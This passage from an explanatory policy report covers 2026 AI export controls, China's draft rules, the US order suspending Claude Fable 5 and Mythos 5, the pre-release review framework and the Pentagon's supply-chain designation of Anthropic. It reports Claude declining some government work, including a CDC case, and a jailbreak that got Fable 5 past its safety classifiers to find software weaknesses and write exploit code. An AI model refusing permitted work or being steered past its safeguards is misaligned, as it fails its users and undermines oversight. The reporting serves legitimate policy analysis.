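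No Chinese model had met the first condition by 20 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models met the second, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The gap comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its weights for each token. A common approximation for the number of training operations is

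$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. One of the four, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters but, going by its name, uses 95 billion at a time. It would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 175 trillion tokens. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would get there after about 7 trillion. A limit on operations alone would therefore miss many of China's largest models. Developers could avoid the limit on size by building slightly smaller models, but Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

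The ranking condition is the hardest to predict. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and a model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or usage. ChinaTalk points out that ranking by usage could cover popular but weaker models.

Under separate entries, the draft would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive category, and require licences for those trained on "important data", with an exception for models that used very little of it. The Straits Times presents important data and size as parts of a single test, but the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats them as separate grounds for control, so under its reading a model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence whatever data it was trained on.

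China's commerce ministry explained its plans in answers to reporters, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Publishing a new model that meets one of the conditions would count as an export, but the developer would get a licence automatically, almost as soon as it applied. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for developers to release large models before the rule is final. The automatic licence would also give officials a record of every major release and a procedure that they could later make stricter.

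Giving foreigners access over the internet would not count as exporting the model, whether they used an app, a website or a connection from their own software. By contrast, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic required a licence for access itself. The table compares the Chinese draft with 4E091.

| What the developer does with a model above the threshold | 4E091 (never enforced) | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
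| Publishes the weights | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Answers foreign users over the internet | No licence | No licence |
| Puts a copy in its own data centre abroad | Exempt for American and allied companies at secure sites outside embargoed countries | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Gives a copy to a foreign customer | Exempt for allied customers at such sites; refusal likely for others | Licence |

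**Registration.** With immediate effect, and until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. This applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The last case resembles Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded agent company that had moved to Singapore. Beijing had to use a security review to reverse that deal. Companies must decide for themselves whether they need to register. The requirement also covers exports that had started but not finished by 16 October.

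Registration is not a licence, and the announcement does not say that officials can refuse a registration. It's less clear what developers of open-weight models must do now. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example of an export that needs registration, and warn companies not to treat the draft's exemptions as current law. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. A cautious developer would register before publishing a model that meets one of the conditions.

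Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. On 20 November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reported that the lists of technologies and of activities requiring registration had not been settled. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as a proposal.

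### Where controls can act after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, places where many users depend on a few suppliers. For a published model, the obvious candidates are the websites that distribute the weights, the cloud companies that run the model for customers, and the suppliers of chips.

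A government could order a download site such as Hugging Face, an American company that hosts most of the popular open models, to remove a model's weights. That would make the model harder to find, but people with copies could post them elsewhere, and Alibaba runs a similar site in China. An order to cloud companies would affect more businesses, because many use open models through a cloud service and never download the weights. Z.ai, for example, offers its models on Amazon's cloud. Chip controls limit how many people someone can serve with a copy, as the eight-chip server shows, but they don't prevent that person from running it.

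How useful these chokepoints are depends on whom the government wants to stop. Peng objects that a ban would bind only legitimate companies. This objection is serious if the aim is to keep a dangerous model from criminals or a foreign army, who need only one copy and a server. It is weaker if the aim is to keep Chinese models out of American banks, because the ban then needs to bind only legitimate companies, most of which would obey.

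Commentators disagree about what governments should do. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) agrees that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act, but wants the government to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. An article in Just Security expects controls on open models to be easy to evade and to reduce US influence, and proposes instead that each model's risks determine how it is released. Tech Policy Press replies that safety reviews will be ineffective unless governments can ban models that fail them, so someone has to find a way to restrict dangerous open-weight models. The last two proposals are compatible as long as the review comes before publication, because afterwards other people already have copies of the model.

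### What changes for someone already running a copy

If the German insurer has downloaded Kimi K2.6 and runs it on Nvidia chips in Frankfurt, the model can answer questions without contacting Moonshot, its developer. Neither China's draft nor any American order to Moonshot would stop the model from working, so the claims handler would notice no change.

**Updates.** The insurer can keep its current version indefinitely and train it further on its own files, but it might not get the next one. Under China's draft, Moonshot could publish a larger successor with an automatic licence. If Beijing stopped granting those licences, the insurer's model would gradually fall behind its competitors'. In the terms used for chips, this would be a supply restriction. The insurer would still get security fixes for the software that runs the model if that software comes from a separate open-source project,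 as is common.

Governments can cut off a developer's help more easily than access to the model itself. Under the draft, Moonshot's engineers would be exporting restricted technology if they sent the insurer unpublished code to make a covered model such as Kimi K3 run faster, even if the weights were public. The registration duty already applies to contracts in progress. A Chinese company that delivered such code in September and owes its customer an improved version in December must register before sending the improved version.

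**Hosting.** An insurer that uses the same model through a cloud company is much more exposed to restrictions. If the US government ordered American cloud companies to stop offering Chinese models, the insurer would lose the service as soon as they complied, although the weights would still be free to download. It could restore the service by renting chips and loading its own copy, which is one reason companies keep open-weight models as fallbacks. The November 2026 rule on rented chips does not by itself stop a cloud company from running a Chinese model for German customers.

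Holders of closed weights depend on the developer even when they own the chips. If BIS had enforced 4E091, a cloud company with a copy of a controlled model in an Indian customer's data centre could probably have left it running, because the rule applied to transfers. Each new version would have needed an export licence. The developer could also require the customer by contract to delete the old version, which it can't do with weights it has published under a permissive licence.

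*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, July 2026) said the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Listing a company would not in itself make it illegal for the insurer to run weights the company had already published, but the insurer could need a licence to send the company American software or technical data to get a fault fixed. The Commerce Department could also act against a Chinese model under its rules on foreign technology. When it used them against Kaspersky, it banned sales and updates in the United States but did not penalise people who kept using the software. If it treated a Chinese model the same way, the insurer's American subsidiary could keep running its copy but could not get new versions from the developer.

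The hardware can create a separate risk. US export rules forbid people to buy or use an item if they know it was made or sold in violation of them. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes that in May 2025 BIS issued guidance on how this prohibition applies to advanced Chinese chips. An insurer that ran its copy on Huawei chips to avoid depending on Nvidia would need legal advice about the chips as well as the model.

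Running a copy can also be legally safer than using the developer's own service. The National Law Review warns that companies subject to US export rules can break them by how they use a Chinese model. If an engineer at an American manufacturer pastes a controlled design into a chatbot hosted in China, the company has probably exported the design. If the engineer instead uses a copy of the same model on the company's own computers in the United States, the design isn't sent abroad, though showing the answer to a foreign colleague could still be a deemed export.

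## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter that ended all use of both models. One letter was enough because no customer had a copy of the weights. Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the US government had never before used export controls to stop an AI model already in wide public use. The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, before any court had ruled on them.

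### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, the public version, smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for dangerous content. If they block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for finding and fixing software weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting such weaknesses than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts.

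Officials were uneasy about Mythos before June. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that the government had approved 111 more organisations for Glasswing, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. They also cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

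The immediate cause of the order was a test at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model.

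The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Accounts of the following hours differ. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and had not heard about a national security threat before then. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix or withdraw the model.

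It is also unclear when the 90 minutes began. Herrera and Nolan place the deadline before the formal letter. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented an Anthropic customer against the government, describes the 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with the letter. The earlier timing fits better with Sacks's account of a request before the order.

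Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had to apply "until further notice" for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model or giving a foreign national access to it, or face criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Applying would not have kept the service running while BIS considered the application. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone by 10pm, but its other models kept working.

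### Why Americans lost access too

The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, and payment details may show a billing country, but neither shows citizenship. A Canadian engineer and an American colleague in the same San Francisco office may share a company account and an internet connection. Export rules also generally treat permanent residents of the United States like citizens, so even a passport check would have misclassified some users.

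Many people use Claude through another company's application, and Anthropic deals with that company rather than with each user. Blocking every connection from abroad would have been quicker, but foreign nationals inside the United States would still have had access, and Anthropic would have broken the order each time one of them used the model.

The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks most of those companies' engineers out of their own models. That probably overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. Still, a developer that can't let some of its engineers work on a model will find it harder to fix the fault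 that led to the ban.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). By 16 June the talks were deadlocked. Later that month Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

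On 26 June Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could use the list to check which organisation an account belonged to, without needing to know users' nationalities. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove wrote in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

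Four days later Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July through its own applications and developer platform, and said it would restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 more narrowly than some news reports suggested. Bove wrote on 1 July that both models were available again to their respective users. Anthropic had announced the day before that it had restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations" under the 26 June approval and was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. This coordination continued after the legal requirement for a licence had ended. In a short update on 1 July, Anthropic said that access to both models was restored but did not specify who had Mythos 5. Its statements therefore confirm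 access only for the approved American organisations.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Offline | Offline |
| 26 to 30 June | Offline | Licence-free for listed organisations; Anthropic began restoring access |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations; wider access still under discussion |

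According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic added that designated officials would be able to test its most capable models and their safeguards before release. Anthropic also promised computing power and staff for joint research with the government.

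Anthropic also trained a new classifier. It blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale takes account of how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could obtain it. Governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action, and Anthropic wants the scale to help create one.

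The government can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Anthropic could therefore have trouble proving that it had kept them.

### The two provisions in the letter

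Lutnick cited two legal provisions, as Mayer Brown explains. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence for specified exports of an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

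The regulation is poorly suited to an order that covered Canadians and Germans. The government could argue that an account in Frankfurt might be a front for a Chinese agency, since anyone can reach a hosted model from anywhere, but the same argument would apply to almost any online service. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for the risk in the models' reported offensive abilities, but knows of no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreign person worldwide.

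The statutory provision could support a worldwide control more easily, but it may require a longer procedure. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice. They read the Act as requiring both steps before the department identifies an emerging technology.

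Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that BIS does not necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters as for licences. That explanation may satisfy the regulation, but if the four members read the Act correctly, it does not address the procedure the Act requires.

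### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions apply to exports of controlled items, so the government would have to show that Fable 5 is such an item and that letting a foreigner use it is an export.

BIS's 2025 control covered model weights, whereas Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown writes that Commerce had never treated a model as controlled technology. Under the Act, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other product, and the letter did not identify any such product. The definition in BIS's regulations includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before today's AI models.

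Commerce could address this problem by adding models to its control list. Harvard Law Review discusses such a listing, and Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category that BIS keeps for items it has not yet classified. Other developers would also learn from a published listing which abilities the government considers dangerous. But listing a model would not settle whether its use over the internet is an export.

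In January 2009, in one of its three advisory opinions on cloud services, BIS considered companies that rented out computing capacity over the internet. It concluded that the service was not subject to export rules because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. Providers therefore did not have to ask about users' nationality, which Anthropic could not check in 2026. However, BIS noted that a separate rule on Americans' support for weapons programmes also covers services, so a provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

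Under the second opinion, from January 2011, cloud companies could let foreign employees maintain their servers without being treated as exporting customers' data to them, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. Giving the employees access to other controlled software or technology could still require a licence.

The third covered customers who use software on a provider's servers without downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software in that case, but added that "there may be export of technology".

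These opinions favour Anthropic's ordinary customers. When the German claims handler asks Fable 5 to summarise a file, the weights stay on the server and only text comes back. The government's argument is stronger for foreign engineers at Anthropic who can inspect or copy the weights, if the weights are controlled at all. The letter did not rely on BIS's unenforced 2025 control on weights.

The government could also argue that some answers contain controlled technology. The 2009 opinion concerned customers who ran their own data through a program, whereas an AI model can give users technical information they did not have. Harvard Law Review notes that this argument would avoid the dispute about remote access, because the provider clearly sends each answer to a user. But Lutnick's letter did not mention answers or specify any controlled technology they might contain. Answers that Fable 5 had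 not yet written would be even harder to cover, because BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

The stalled Remote Access Security Act passed the House 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 and went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item located elsewhere, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. This definition would cover a Canadian in San Francisco using a model on a server in Virginia.

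The House text sets no minimum amount of computing power, so it is broader than ChinaTalk's description of the bill suggests. But Commerce would still have to show that a model is an item under US export jurisdiction.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have power over remote access, but the *Changji Esquel* ruling suggests that a court might give that inference little weight.

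Lawyers disagreed about the order's prospects in court. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" and might conflict with free-speech rulings on published code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Both could be right, because the order may depend on a strained reading of export law and still survive the limited review that courts give export controls.

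### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued the government on 23 June, is an American company based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm from the suspension "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company could not regain the ground it lost to competitors in that time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

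MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block while the case continued. Anthropic did not join the suit. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working with it.

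Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether a hosted model is a controlled item or whether using one is an export. BIS can therefore make the same claims in another letter, and the provider that receives it will have no ruling on such an order to cite.

### The government's reasons and the replies

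Lutnick's letter gave the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence as the reason for the order. Anthropic complained that it contained no specifics. In public, officials talked mainly about the jailbreak. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using it, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their discussions.

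Kessler denied that the order was based on Jassy's warning. He told the committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's tests do not explain the order, unless officials thought even very strong safeguards were inadequate for a model this capable.

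Anthropic mainly argued that other models could do everything the jailbreak had revealed. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same software weaknesses. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said the jailbreak had only got the model to do routine defensive work that this margin would normally block.

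These tests are good evidence that the reported jailbreak was not very dangerous, but they do not show what a broader one could have unlocked. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and Anthropic said someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of abilities. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed the level Mythos had reached. The abilities a broader jailbreak could unlock are a stronger reason for the order than the reported jailbreak.

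The terms of Fable 5's return are hard to reconcile with that case. The new classifier blocks one technique, but someone could still find a universal jailbreak. A concern about the reported technique would also have applied to weaker models, and a concern about the underlying model doesn't explain why Commerce let it return after 18 days. In exchange, the government got early access to future models and prompt warnings about misuse, which could help it respond to a more serious jailbreak.

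An export control is also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the order and kept serving every American. The administration's earlier demand to fix or withdraw the models suggests it wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have no option but one-off private orders.

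Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order might make developers less open with the government about their models. The government could then be slower to learn of the next serious jailbreak.

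Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. In reply to a Republican member, Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a framework that the June executive order describes as voluntary. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward.

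## Government approval before release and bans on official purchase

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for people who were already using it. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Delaying a model at that stage doesn't interrupt service, because customers keep the models they have. In February, the administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but other customers could still use Claude.

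### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and design a voluntary framework for examining new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, to help protect critical infrastructure.

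The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, not from public release as press reports usually say, and it doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If they had it for three weeks, the public could wait 51 days. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, an earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days, but industry representatives argued that this would slow releases.

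The order gives the government no power to refuse a release. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials were still testing a model on day 45, the developer could legally release it but could not use the order to make them finish.

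A delay of fixed length would do customers little harm. If every release is delayed by 30 days, each model arrives a month late, but the time between releases need not grow, because the developer can work on the next model in the meantime. The delay would do more harm when a new model fixes a dangerous fault in the old one.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The first known delay came before the framework existed. In late June the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of users, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* on 29 June that the model was waiting for government approval. The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, so OpenAI had no published procedure to follow. Its customers could still use GPT-5.5 while they waited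 for the upgrade.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Most of the public details come from Axios, as quoted by the technology blog Techdirt. The White House invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to hear an overview. Developers can submit models up to 30 days before public release. The government then tests their cyber abilities and shares the models with federal agencies and trusted companies.

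The framework reportedly leaves out open models. That is odd if the aim is to prevent harm, since nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. One possible reason is that many of the leading open models are Chinese, and their developers are unlikely to offer them to the NSA.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists some of what outsiders did not know: which models it covers, who has access to the text, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter to allied governments that want to test a model before their citizens use it.

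### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary in name only. Lee treats the GPT-5.6 delay as evidence that the government was applying a new policy to the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. The newsletter article *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains why developers might feel they have to take part. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the early users, which makes taking part commercially valuable. And Commerce had just shown that it could force a developer to withdraw a model within hours, as BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, reminded companies in July.

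The administration's account is based on the text of section 3(c). *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that, around the time of the signing, the White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also treats the scheme as voluntary. It warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, a risk that would not arise if participation were mandatory.

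Under a true licensing system, a developer must ask permission, the authority can refuse, and releasing the model anyway is an offence. The framework has none of these features. But the events of June make ignoring a government request look very risky for the few developers with the strongest models, and in that sense the critics are right. They have little evidence from the period since August, because the Fable 5 withdrawal and the GPT-5.6 delay both came earlier. If a developer released a covered model without showing it to the government and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence for the administration's position, but outsiders might not recognise such a case because they don't know which models are covered.

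The word "licensing" overstates the protection that the voluntary review gives developers. A licensed company has a document it can show to customers and, if necessary, to a judge, whereas a developer that completes the review gets no promise that Commerce will leave the model alone afterwards. If officials ask the developer to delay release, it has no formal refusal to appeal against.

### The February ban on federal use of Claude

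The purchase ban arose from a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

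Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

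Civilian agencies had almost no transition period. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform that day, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to identify what depended on it and look for alternatives. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of that week.

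A Pentagon memo of 5 March gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which would have been by 1 September. The Pentagon therefore planned to keep Claude for months despite calling it a security risk, while agencies that had made no such finding lost it within days. Military systems are probably harder to change. Anthropic also had no technical means of switching off the copies of Claude already running on them, so the Pentagon could decide how quickly to remove them.

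### What contractors had to stop

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products someone might sabotage or tamper with. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both section 3252, a defence procurement law that covers national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

Under Hegseth's announcement, for example, a company that makes boots for the Army had to stop using Claude altogether, even if it used Claude only to answer customers' emails. Section 3252 would not affect such a company, because boots are not part of a national security system. Under FASCSA, the effect depends on the company's contract. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that contractors with the relevant clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work,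 report it, and stop if the department tells them to. Whether that extends to office tasks such as answering customers' emails will vary from case to case.

Many companies reacted before they knew which rule applied to them. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

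### Two courts and two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws have different review procedures (Mayer Brown, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the President's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under FASCSA, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation made under that law. It considered the financial risk to one company less serious than judges interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation in early June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

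Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She noted that a Pentagon official had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. In April, the NSA was reportedly starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model. She saw both facts as inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

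On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the FASCSA designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train restrictions into Claude, and that a defence system might then "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

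The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes differ. Section 3252 requires a risk that an "adversary" will subvert a system, while FASCSA also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the D.C. Circuit held that such manipulation need not be malicious. The courts disagree about the government's motive, however. Judge Lin concluded that the government punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

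The evidence on sabotage favours Anthropic. The government abandoned its claim that the company could alter Claude after delivery, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The majority's concern about refusals has more support, because Claude had declined some government tasks. But in the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

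On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December. Meanwhile, contractors should treat the FASCSA designation as binding, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

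| Measure | Who had to stop using Claude | Time allowed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
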